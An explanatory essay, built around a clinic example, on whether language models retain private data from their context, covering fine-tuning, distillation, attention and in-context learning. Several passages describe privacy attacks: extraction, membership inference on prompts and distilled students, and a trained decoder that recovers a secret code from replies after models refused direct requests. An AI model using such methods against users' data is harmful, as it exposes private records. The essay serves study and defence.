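# Learning from private information in a model's context without storing it in the weights

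## What the question asks: context, weights and two kinds of leakage

A large language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Hospitals, law firms and ordinary users now give such models private documents. A model can read a document while it writes an answer, or a developer can train the model on the document, which changes the model itself. Reading seems much safer if the document is gone once the answer is finished. Whether it is safer depends on what else happens to the document and on what counts as a leak.

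### How a model takes in information

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. A model's context window is the text it can read while producing an answer, and Anthropic compares it to working memory. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training and keeps from one conversation to the next.

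During training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a passage. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Gradient descent uses calculus to find, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, moves each weight a tiny step that way, and repeats the process on the next passage. OpenAI tells users in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". This fairly describes the mechanism, since the weights contain no file that one could open, but it does not settle whether the model can reproduce the text. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) count a training example as memorized if a suitable prompt can get the model to generate a near-copy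 of it, and they do not claim that the model "contains" the example in any other sense.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some task, usually pairs of an input and a desired answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher.

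Typing a prompt into a chat window does not change the model's weights, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. It changes the context and the activations, which are the temporary values the network computes on the way to an answer. A model may still do a task better because of what it has just read, such as a few worked examples. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning.

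### One record, four situations

Suppose a clinic keeps a record for a patient, Mrs Lind. It lists her complaint, her medication and a four-digit code, 4071, which she gives at the pharmacy to collect her prescriptions. The clinic wants a language model to write letters to its patients.

The simplest arrangement is inference with fixed weights. A nurse puts the record into the prompt and asks for a letter, and the weights do not change. Products with a "memory" feature do not change them either. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes how Claude writes a note in one conversation and the application inserts it into the context of the next. If somebody mentions Mrs Lind's code on Tuesday, it could therefore turn up on Thursday without any training in between. The code is stored in a text file, which the clinic can delete.

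The clinic may also want a model that writes better letters, and fine-tune it on good ones from the past. Now the record is in the context *during training*. Each example has an input *x* (the record and the instruction) and an answer *y* (the letter, token by token), and the usual loss is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

The record appears only behind the bar, as something given. Training does not penalize the model for failing to predict it, a practice known as loss masking. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the record still affects the weights, because it influences the model's predictions and through them the updates. If the letter repeats the code ("please quote 4071"), the code also becomes a prediction target. Reinforcement learning is a variant of the same situation. In the procedure that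 Pappu and colleagues studied, the reinforcement stage took only the prompts from the data and discarded the original answers, so the learning signal came from a score on whatever the model wrote.

If the clinic does not want the finished model to handle records at all, it can use a teacher model. The student receives only the task and drafts a letter. The teacher receives the task, the record and the student's draft, and supplies its own next-token probabilities at each token of the draft. Training then adjusts the student's weights to move its probabilities towards the teacher's. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, because the student learns on text that it wrote itself, and on-policy *self*-distillation when teacher and student are the same model with different contexts. The record never enters the student's context, but it can still affect the student's weights. *Leaky Students*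 (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) examines almost exactly this case, with confidential clinical annotations given to the teacher and only the case description given to the student. It observes that the annotations shape the teacher's feedback and consequently the student's weights.

In the remaining situation, the model first sees the conversation only at inference, but the provider stores it and later uses it to train a future model. Here the answer depends on terms of service more than on machine learning. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on content from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, and it excludes business and API customers by default. Under Anthropic's 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, consumer users choose whether to allow training, and the company keeps the data of those who agree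 for up to five years. It also excludes commercial customers. A nurse who has opted out of training on a personal ChatGPT account but clicks "thumbs up" on a nicely written letter lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation, including the record. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation for future training, but deletion does not change models it has already trained.

People who ask whether a model can "learn from private data without storing it" often have one of these situations in mind but reassure themselves with facts about another. For example, a model's weights stay fixed during a chat, but that has no bearing on what a student model stores in its weights when it learns from a teacher model that has a private chart in its context.

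### Two meanings of "privileged"

The word "privileged" adds to the confusion. In everyday and legal use, privileged information is confidential. Mrs Lind's record is privileged in this sense because outsiders have no right to it. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) gives the standard machine-learning sense, in which the teacher has signals during training that the student will not receive at inference. These signals need not be sensitive. The typical example is the worked solution to a mathematics problem, which may be printed in a textbook.

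Information can be privileged in one sense but not the other. The textbook solution is privileged only in the technical sense. The record that the nurse pastes into a prompt is confidential, but it is not privileged in the technical sense, because there is no training and no student that lacks the record. Both senses apply only when a teacher reads the record and a student does not. From here on, "privileged" has the technical meaning, and "private" or "confidential" covers the other.

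### What counts as a leak

"Leakage" also has more than one sense. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents with language models into five types, including the regurgitation of training data, the exposure of stored chats through a provider, and the escape of context through an assistant's inputs and outputs. They found that 92% of the AI privacy papers they reviewed from leading conferences dealt with training-data memorization or with cryptographic protection against exposed chats, so the escape of context has been studied comparatively little. Researchers working on self-distillation use the same word for something that need not involve privacy. In *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), leakage means the shortcuts that a student model learns in training but that won't be available at test time.

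The question involves three problems, any of which can occur without the others. *Leakage into the weights* means that someone can recover information about context data from the model after the data has left the context. *Leakage through outputs* means that someone can recover such information from the model's answers while the data is still in the context. *Appeal to absent information* means that a trained model writes as if it could see a hint that only its teacher saw.

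The first kind of leakage is through the model's outputs. The clinic runs an assistant with fixed weights, puts Mrs Lind's record in its context, and instructs it never to reveal the code. An outsider who asks for the code gets a refusal. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues tested this arrangement on eight commercial models in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026). The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then made harmless requests and trained a separate decoder to detect statistical traces of the secret in the replies. An attacker can train such a decoder by giving the same model secrets of his own choosing and observing how its replies vary. On the most exposed model, Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder recovered all of a four-digit secret 82% of the time, which was the best result across many prompts and decoders. On two of the eight models, recovery was no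 better than chance at that length. This leakage happens without any change to the weights, so once the record is removed from the context, the outsider has nothing left to find.

Private information can leak into the weights without an output leak of this kind. Suppose the clinic blacks out the code in the training inputs but forgets that the letters, which serve as the answers, still contain it. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran this experiment with synthetic emails instead of medical letters. After training on each email 16 times with the code hidden only in the input, a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) could often reproduce the code exactly. The code was only ever in the answers, so it was never context data, but the result shows that a model can reproduce a secret stored in its weights. In the clinic's case, a stranger could type the opening of Mrs Lind's letter months later and the model could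 complete it with 4071, even though nobody had given it her record.

The weights can also do harm without revealing the code. Lu and colleagues note that a student may reveal *that* a record was used without reproducing any of it. If the clinic treats only one disease, anyone who learns that Mrs Lind's record was in the training set also learns her diagnosis.

A model can also appeal to information it does not have. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows the output of a model after self-distillation with a teacher that had reference solutions. In the middle of a statistics problem, the model writes, "But wait, the reference solution says 'No'", and starts doubting its own calculation, although it had no reference solution. In the clinic example, a student drafting a letter for a new patient might write "according to the chart, the code is 5512" when there is no chart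 and the number is made up. This is an embarrassing defect, but no patient's data has escaped, because the student has only picked up a phrase from a teacher that did have charts. Yang and colleagues also argue that this kind of training pushes the weights to encode correlations between questions and their reference solutions. If they are right, appeals to absent information and real leakage into the weights may well tend to appear together. To establish real leakage, one would have to check whether the "chart" contains anything true about a patient in the training data, since the phrase alone is not enough.

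### How to tell whether a model knows something

Privacy tests check this, and they come in a few basic forms. An *extraction* test tries to recover the private text itself. Pappu and colleagues, for example, prompt the model with the first part of a training example and compare its continuation with the real one. They count a match if the number of single edits needed to turn one into the other is at most a tenth of the length. A successful extraction is vivid evidence of a leak, but a failed one is weak evidence of safety because another prompt might have worked.

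In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a candidate record tries to determine whether it was in the training data (or, in the other setting, whether it is in the context). The attack gives each candidate a score, and its performance is usually summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Lu and colleagues' attack on distilled students averaged 0.875 over 15 models.

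Both tests are hard to interpret because a model can be right about a text it has never seen. Pappu and colleagues give the example of a line of code that ends in "range(10", where any competent model would close the bracket. Or suppose that Mrs Lind's code were not 4071 but 1958, the year of her birth. Asked for the code of a 68-year-old woman, a model with no knowledge of her might guess 1958 quite often, since people do use their birth years as codes. If the clinic's model gives the right answer in 30 attempts out of 100, and a model trained in the same way without her record does so in 28, there is very little evidence that the clinic's model learned the code from her record.

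*Counterfactual memorization*, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, introduced for language models, makes this comparison the definition. For a text *x*,

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

where performance is the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly. Retraining a model for every text would be hopeless, so they trained 400 models on each of three datasets, every model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was then in the training set of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. An old news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Stock-market notices that a website had produced from a template scored under 0.04, because a model without that particular notice had read hundreds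 like it. For the clinic this separates what is private from what is merely familiar. "Return if symptoms persist" stands in a thousand records and taking out one of them changes nothing, whereas 4071 stands in one. Low scores do need some care, though. The hardest texts also scored low, for the different reason that even the models trained on them had failed to learn them.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its earlier version requires no extra training, but Lu and colleagues explain that it is misleading because the difference reflects all the training records together. Other patients' letters may have raised the same probabilities that Mrs Lind's did. They therefore trained eight reference models on similar data without the candidate records. On one mathematics model, the average loss on freshly sampled text distinguished members from non-members no better than chance (AUROC 0.502). Scoring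 the same kind of text token by token, and giving most weight to tokens to which the model assigned a higher probability than any of the eight references did, raised the figure to 0.916. Pappu and colleagues used a single fixed control model that had seen none of the test examples, as an approximation that requires less compute. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, with and without a record, to set a mathematical limit on how much that record can affect the result.

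Auditors can do without a control model by making the secret random. A model that never saw a randomly drawn four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. This is why auditors plant canaries, which are invented records with random secrets, and why some also check how high the true code ranks among all 10,000 possibilities. A random secret makes a lucky guess unlikely, but if the record is in the context during the test, the model may simply have copied the code from there. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with the code removed from the input, and again with a different code in its place. A model that had learned to copy gave the new code, while one that had stored the old code could produce it without any code in the input.

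## How a model learns from its context while its weights stay fixed

To answer with a new code from a record in its input, a model has to copy the code without changing its weights. Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, do this through a mechanism called attention.

### How attention carries a fact forward

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The second, a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each vector separately. A fact can therefore move from one place in the text to another only through attention.

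An attention layer multiplies each token's vector *h* by three weight matrices to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The key works like the label on a drawer, the value like the contents, and the query like a search term. Suppose the clinic's model has written "please quote" and needs the next token. The layer compares the query at this position with the key of every token so far, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A good match gives a high score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, so that scores of 3, 0 and 0 become 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Finally, the layer mixes the values in these proportions and adds the mixture to the current vector. In the notation of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, slightly simplified, this is

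h ← h + P(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …), with aᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / [exp(k₁·q) + exp(k₂·q) + …]

where P is another weight matrix. If the token that scored 3 holds the code in Mrs Lind's record, nearly all of the mixture comes from the code, and later layers can turn it into a high probability for "4071".

The matrices are weights, and they are the same for every user. The queries, keys and values are activations, which the model computes by applying the matrices to this particular text. Since a model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, the software that runs the model keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache, rather than computing them again. The cache has entries for every token in every layer, so it grows with the conversation. During the conversation, Mrs Lind's code is stored in the cache. The cache is not anonymized, so the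 clinic should treat it as a copy of her record. It normally disappears when the software frees the memory, although some providers keep caches and logs for longer.

### Three accounts of in-context learning

Copying a code is the simplest case. Models also pick up rules from a few examples in a prompt, but how they do this is much less clear. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory, still lists the mechanism as an open question.

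Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one theme and format, which they call its concept. A model that predicts text well must work out the concept from the first few sentences. Given "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it has to weigh whether a nationality or, say, an occupation comes next. Its prediction averages over the possible concepts:

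p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that occupations start out nine times as likely as nationalities, and that each example fits the nationality concept ten times better than the occupation concept. The odds on nationality go from 1:9 to 10:9 after one example, 100:9 after two and 1000:9 after three, a probability of about 99%.

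Xie and colleagues proved that predictions of this kind become optimal as the examples accumulate, even though bare lists of names and nationalities are rare in pretraining data. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that text is generated by hidden Markov models, a fairly simple statistical process, and that the right concept is already among those in the pretraining data. In small networks trained on synthetic text, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. On this account, the weights store the starting odds and what text from each concept looks like. The revised odds depend on the prompt, so the next conversation starts again from 1:9.

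Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that attention can carry out gradient descent during the forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a prediction. In their account, the attention layer fits a tiny temporary model to the examples in the context, while the language model's own weights stay fixed.

For example, a clinic might have a private dosing rule of two tablets per 10 kg of body weight. The prompt contains two examples, a 10 kg child who gets 2 tablets and a 20 kg child who gets 4, and a question about a 30 kg child. If *x* is the weight in tens of kilograms and *y* is the number of tablets, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is *x* = 3.

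Take gradient descent first. The temporary model is y = wx, starting from w = 0, and its loss is half the mean squared error:

L(w) = ¼[(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

At *w* = 0 the slope of this loss is ½[(0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2] = −5. One step with a learning rate of 0.4 moves *w* from 0 to 0.4 × 5 = 2. The prediction for the third child is then 2 × 3 = 6 tablets.

Now do the same with linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, so that the raw scores multiply the values. Let each example's key be its *x* and its value be its *y*, let the query be 3, and let P be 0.2 (the learning rate divided by the number of examples). The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the output is

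0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

The answers agree because the two calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into *w* and then multiplies by 3. Attention multiplies by 3 first and then combines the results, so the learned weight, w = 2, never appears in its calculation.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved the general version, in which the inputs can have any number of dimensions and the temporary model can start from a value other than zero. They also trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, and its predictions came to match almost exactly those of one gradient step with a learning rate tuned by training. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, had reached a similar idea in parallel, but their construction needs several layers for one step.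 Von Oswald and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether training would ever arrive at those weights.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to real language models. The networks in these experiments only did regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. The two changed the model's outputs in different ways and differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples. Even for linear regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a faster method than gradient descent, one that also uses the curvature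 of the loss. The safest reading is that attention can do gradient descent, but it is unclear whether large language models generally do.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a claim that holds for any prompt, with or without examples. They look at one attention layer and the MLP after it, whose first weight matrix is W. Without the context, attention passes some vector *a* to the MLP. With the context it passes *a* + δ, where δ is the difference the context makes. The MLP therefore computes W(a + δ). But the same result would come out with no context at all if the matrix were W + ΔW, where

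ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

since multiplying this ΔW by *a* gives exactly Wδ. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, meaning that two vectors are enough to specify it. With single numbers in place of vectors, let W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 3. The MLP computes 3 × 5 = 15. A weight of 7.5 and no context would also give 7.5 × 2 = 15, so it is *as if* the context had raised the weight from 3 to 7.5. Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer to about six decimal places, and Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to the design of Google's Gemma models.

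### Does an implicit update store anything?

This kind of "weight update" during inference doesn't change the stored weights. In the example, the computer multiplies 3 by 5, and the weight stored in its memory stays at 3 before, during and after the prompt. An analyst calculates the figure of 7.5 to describe the effect. Dherin and colleagues state that the equivalent calculation is "never performed on the hardware".

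The formula also has δ as a factor of ΔW. Without a context δ is zero, so removing the context makes ΔW zero and leaves no trace of the context for a later user to find.

The update also differs for every token. Suppose that at the next token a = 1 and δ is again 3. The MLP now computes 3 × 4 = 12. To get 12 without the context, the weight would have to be 12, but for the previous token it had to be 7.5, so no single weight reproduces both outputs. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, one fixed update probably cannot represent a context exactly. They also concede that describing the changing ΔW as gradient descent is partly a matter of algebra, because one can write any sequence of changes as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss.

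The implicit update leaves the stored weights unchanged during inference, but it can be turned into a real one. The same researchers computed a single compromise patch from as many as 100 different queries. In a one-layer transformer that did linear regression, adding this patch to the weights roughly reproduced the effect of the context, even on queries that weren't used to compute it. An operator who saved such a patch would move the context into the weights, where it would stay after the prompt was gone.

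Which of the three accounts is right makes little difference to the privacy question. They differ on what the forward pass computes, but in all three it uses the trained weights without changing them.

### The fixed-weights argument

This gives the core of a strict argument, which needs two more premises:

1. *Fixed weights.* The weights are the same after the conversation as before it.
2. *Clean training.* The private data played no part in the training that produced the weights.
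3. *No way back.* Nothing that comes out of the conversation enters any later training.

Therefore the weights carry no information that came from the private context.

If Mrs Lind's code had been 5512 instead of 4071 and everything else had happened the same way, the model's weights would be identical. Training never used the code, and neither the conversation nor any later training would have changed the weights, so somebody who has only the weights cannot tell which code is hers. Counterfactual memorization, the difference between models trained with and without a record, is therefore zero here.

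The conclusion is that the weights contain no information that came from the private context, though they may still contain information about it. For example, a patient's record may say that she takes metformin for type 2 diabetes. Any medically literate model already associates the drug with the disease, and anyone can extract that association from the weights. The weights therefore help to predict what is in her record, but they would contain the same information if she had never been to the clinic. A clinic can promise patients that the conversation added no information to the weights, but it would be promising too much if it said "the model knows nothing about you".

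The premise that the weights stay fixed is the easiest to check, because an operator can compare checksums of the weight file from before and after use. It is false for any product that keeps training while people use it or that saves patches of the kind just described.

Showing that the training data was clean is much harder, because nobody can read through a pretraining corpus. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and used an automatic classifier to remove documents with anachronisms. The model still knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through wrong dates in a document's metadata or a modern editor's introduction to an old book. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes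 early language models that seemed to have knowledge absent from their training data, including one that researchers could still get to produce some basic French. Unwanted passages are often inside otherwise harmless documents. Labelling text accurately enough to filter it at scale is also difficult, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes.

A clinic has an advantage over talkie's developers because its records were presumably never on the public web. But unlike them, it usually cannot inspect the training data of the model it uses. If an earlier data breach put Mrs Lind's record online, the model may have been trained on it without anybody at the clinic knowing.

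The premise that information in the context never reaches the weights depends on people and contracts. A provider may train on stored chats, and a letter that the model wrote from the record may go into next year's fine-tuning set as an example of good style. Scores alone can also carry information into the weights. Levine and colleagues took care not to fine-tune talkie on existing modern chat transcripts, but they used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers during reinforcement learning. An earlier, smaller version came out of this stage writing in listicles rather than in the style of 1930, though nobody had given it listicles to imitate. For the premise to hold, the clinic has to keep the record, the model's outputs and any ratings of those outputs out of training.

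Even when all three premises hold, the argument rules out only leakage into the weights, and leakage through outputs remains possible.

### Learning in context compared with fine-tuning

The argument would have little practical use if a model with fixed weights could learn almost nothing new from its context. Several groups have compared the results of giving the same model the same information in its context and through fine-tuning.

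Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of learning using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of their tests used an existing set of statements about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For the celebrities in the test, the training data always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four options. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its context, but almost never right after fine-tuning on the same data.

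Near-zero accuracy is worse than guessing, which would give about 25%. The fine-tuned model always chose names that came after a description in its training data, and these were the wrong ones. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, and this affected its choices more than the fact itself did.

Context had a smaller advantage in the other tests by Lampinen and colleagues. To rule out help from pretraining, they wrote facts in nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Context still worked better than fine-tuning for reversing these comparisons, though by a smaller margin, and much better for simple syllogisms. They also built a larger world of 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short articles. Here fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer, and context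 was only moderately better. When the articles contained just one fact about a category and the test asked for everything that followed from it, context hardly helped. These results all come from one fairly old model.

They also found a way to close the gap. They had the model read the training data in context and write out what followed from it, including the reversed statements, and then added these inferences to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then often did as well as context or better. This is worse for privacy than either method alone, because the weights are trained on both the original data and what the model inferred from it in context. The method clearly violates the no-way-back premise, but people would adopt it for good engineering reasons.

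Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got nearly the opposite result on a different kind of task. They invented grammars that generate strings of symbols and tested whether 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, give a valid string a higher probability than the same string with one error. With enough training strings (512, for example), fine-tuning brought every model above an AUROC of 0.99. With 32 strings in the context, the model families' average AUROC ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning usually did better even with equal amounts of data, and only a few models came close to it in context. On altered versions of the grammar, fine-tuning and in-context learning did equally well.

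I don't think these studies contradict each other, because they test different things. Lampinen and colleagues mostly examine whether a model can use a stated fact flexibly, and Ghosh and colleagues examine whether it can learn a statistical regularity from many examples. The clinic needs a model that can do both. Mrs Lind's medication is a fact, which the model will probably handle better if it is in the prompt. The clinic's way of writing letters is a regularity spread over thousands of documents, so fine-tuning has more to offer there. The facts about individuals are more sensitive than the letter-writing style.

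More recent work on fine-tuning strengthens the case for keeping facts in the context. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that the models had previously got right only 3.8% to 6% of the time. One fact might be that a certain gene is expressed in the embryo, and another that the drug mecasermin targets this gene. After fine-tuning, the models answered direct questions about either fact correctly at least 97% of the time, but they were right only 5% to 18% of the time when they had to combine the two, for example to name a drug that targets a gene expressed in the embryo.

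The model had stored the facts. When Dai and colleagues copied its internal representation of the gene or drug in the question from one layer to another, choosing the best layer each time, accuracy on the chained questions rose by a factor of two to six. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning stores facts where the model can recite them, but often not where it can use them in reasoning. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) likewise finds that retrieving a fine-tuned fact depends on the form in which the model saw it in training. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to handle private facts, because the model uses them badly and an attacker who finds the right wording can still get it to recite them. A model's failure to reverse a fact doesn't keep that fact private either. A model trained on "Mrs Lind's code is 4071" may be unable to say whose code 4071 is, but an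 attacker would ask for Mrs Lind's code.

Models still learn poorly from some contexts. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 expert-written contexts full of material that models could not have met before, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone network, with 1,899 tasks that depend on it. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Models solved only 11.8% of the tasks that required discovering a law in experimental data or working within a simulation. Many of the failures came from ignoring information in the context. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods for making better use of a context and found that they did little better than supplying the full text. The scores are for models of early 2026 and are probably out of date.

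In a control experiment in the same study, Dou and colleagues removed the context, and the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks. Nearly all its correct answers therefore depended on text it had just read. The result also suggests that inventing material is a more reliable way to get clean training than filtering out real material.

### Models that never learned the subject

The most direct test of this idea is to build a model that lacks some body of knowledge and then supply that knowledge in the context. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their aim was safety rather than privacy, but the set-up is almost exactly the one in the fixed-weights argument.

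The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, including a baseline trained on the unfiltered data. For the strictest filter, they compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics and dropped every training document that contained two or more of them. This removed about 8% of the pretraining data, including a good deal of harmless science. On questions about the hazardous topics, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each answer without being shown the alternatives. Their general knowledge did not suffer noticeably. They also resisted attempts to restore the hazardous knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

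O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, one per abstract. Each question was meant to be answerable from memory by an expert but not by a layperson, and trivial for anyone with the abstract at hand. In the closed-book version, the models were given only the question. In the open-book version, they were also given the abstract. The filtered models, like the baseline, performed well with the abstract in context, which showed that they could use knowledge that had been kept out of their weights.

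The exam tests only reading comprehension, because the questions were designed to be easy for anyone with the abstract. A model that can find an answer in an abstract may be far from able to plan an experiment. Multiple-choice tests are also easy to game. For example, always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the public benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used elsewhere in the study. But a reading comprehension test is enough to show whether a model can use information that its weights lack.

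The filtered models still had a lot of help from their weights, because they had learned English and a fair amount of ordinary biology from the data that remained. Talkie had less to build on, since its training text ends in 1930, before digital computers. Levine and colleagues gave it a few Python functions as examples and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is impressive for a model trained on such old text, but all its correct programs were either one-liners or small changes to an example, and it did far worse than a model of the same design trained on the modern web. The comparison with the filtered models is loose, since writing code is harder than picking an answer, but it fits the general pattern that models can pick up missing facts from their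 context quite easily and have more trouble picking up a missing skill.

The weights can also block learning from the context. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Filtered models trained this way resisted answering correctly even when the answer was in the context. No defence in the study, including this one, worked against an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the abstract.

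Follow-up work has concentrated on keeping knowledge out of the weights for longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, from time to time during pretraining, also trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to make a one-billion-parameter model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Although this makes it harder to train the knowledge into the weights, the model may still be able to read a medical paper in its context.

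O'Brien and colleagues count a model's ability to use information in its context as a limitation of filtering for open models, since anyone can download them and run them with any text. They point out that the same ability could be an advantage when a model stays on a company's servers. The company could keep sensitive material in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A clinic could do the same with its records and decide, for each request, what the model sees, which it couldn't do if the records were stored in the weights.

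## What answers reveal about private data in the context

Records that stay in a database never reach the weights, but the model still reads a patient's record whenever it answers a question about that patient. The answer depends on the record, so anyone who sees the answer may learn something about the record, even if they aren't allowed to read it.

### Confidence in text the model has just read

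Some of this leakage is plain repetition. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang et al., 2024) reports a test in which Llama 3 8B summarized 1,000 news articles in at most 50 tokens each. In 285 summaries, at least half of the tokens came directly from the article. When the same model answered biomedical questions with a research abstract in its context, it repeated that much in only 58 of 1,000 answers. A summary has to draw on the text, whereas the model could answer some of the questions from what it already knew.

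An answer can also reveal private data without repeating it. Suppose the clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and the prompt includes four old messages with their labels as examples, one of them from Mrs Lind. If somebody submits her message again, the model can match it through attention to the labelled copy in the prompt, and might give that label a probability of 97%, compared with perhaps 80% for a similar message that isn't in the prompt. Somebody who has a copy of her message and can see the probabilities can therefore guess that the clinic used it, which is a form of membership inference that targets the context instead of the training data.

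### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

In *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in confidence on GPT2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each of four text classification tasks, they tried 1,000 prompts with four labelled examples each and kept the 50 that worked best. Their attacker knew the correct label of each candidate text and saw the probability that the model gave to that label. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, this probability alone separated examples in the prompt from other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72.

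The worst cases are hard to see in an average, so researchers also measure how well an attack works when it produces few false positives. They set the threshold so high that the attack wrongly flags only, say, one in 1,000 texts that were not in the prompt, then measure what share of the texts that were in the prompt it correctly flags, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Duan and colleagues ran this test on prompted models and on fine-tuned models of roughly the same accuracy:

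| Task | Examples used in fine-tuning | Caught at 0.1% false alarms: prompted | Caught at 0.1% false alarms: fine-tuned | Caught at 10% false alarms: prompted | Caught at 10% false alarms: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (agnews) | 512 | 22.2% | 0.1% | 66.1% | 10.5% |
| Speaker's commitment to a claim (cb) | 16 | 27.2% | 5.1% | 63.2% | 32.5% |
| Film reviews (sst2) | 5,536 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 40.2% | 16.7% |
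| Question types (trec) | 32 | 1.9% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 25.8% |

At the strict threshold, the attack identified at least five times as many examples from prompts as from fine-tuning data. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of examples, since each of four examples in a prompt affects the answer far more than each of 5,536 training examples. The gap is much narrower for the two tasks with small fine-tuning sets, and on the question-type task, the attack identified more examples from fine-tuning data than from prompts at the looser threshold.

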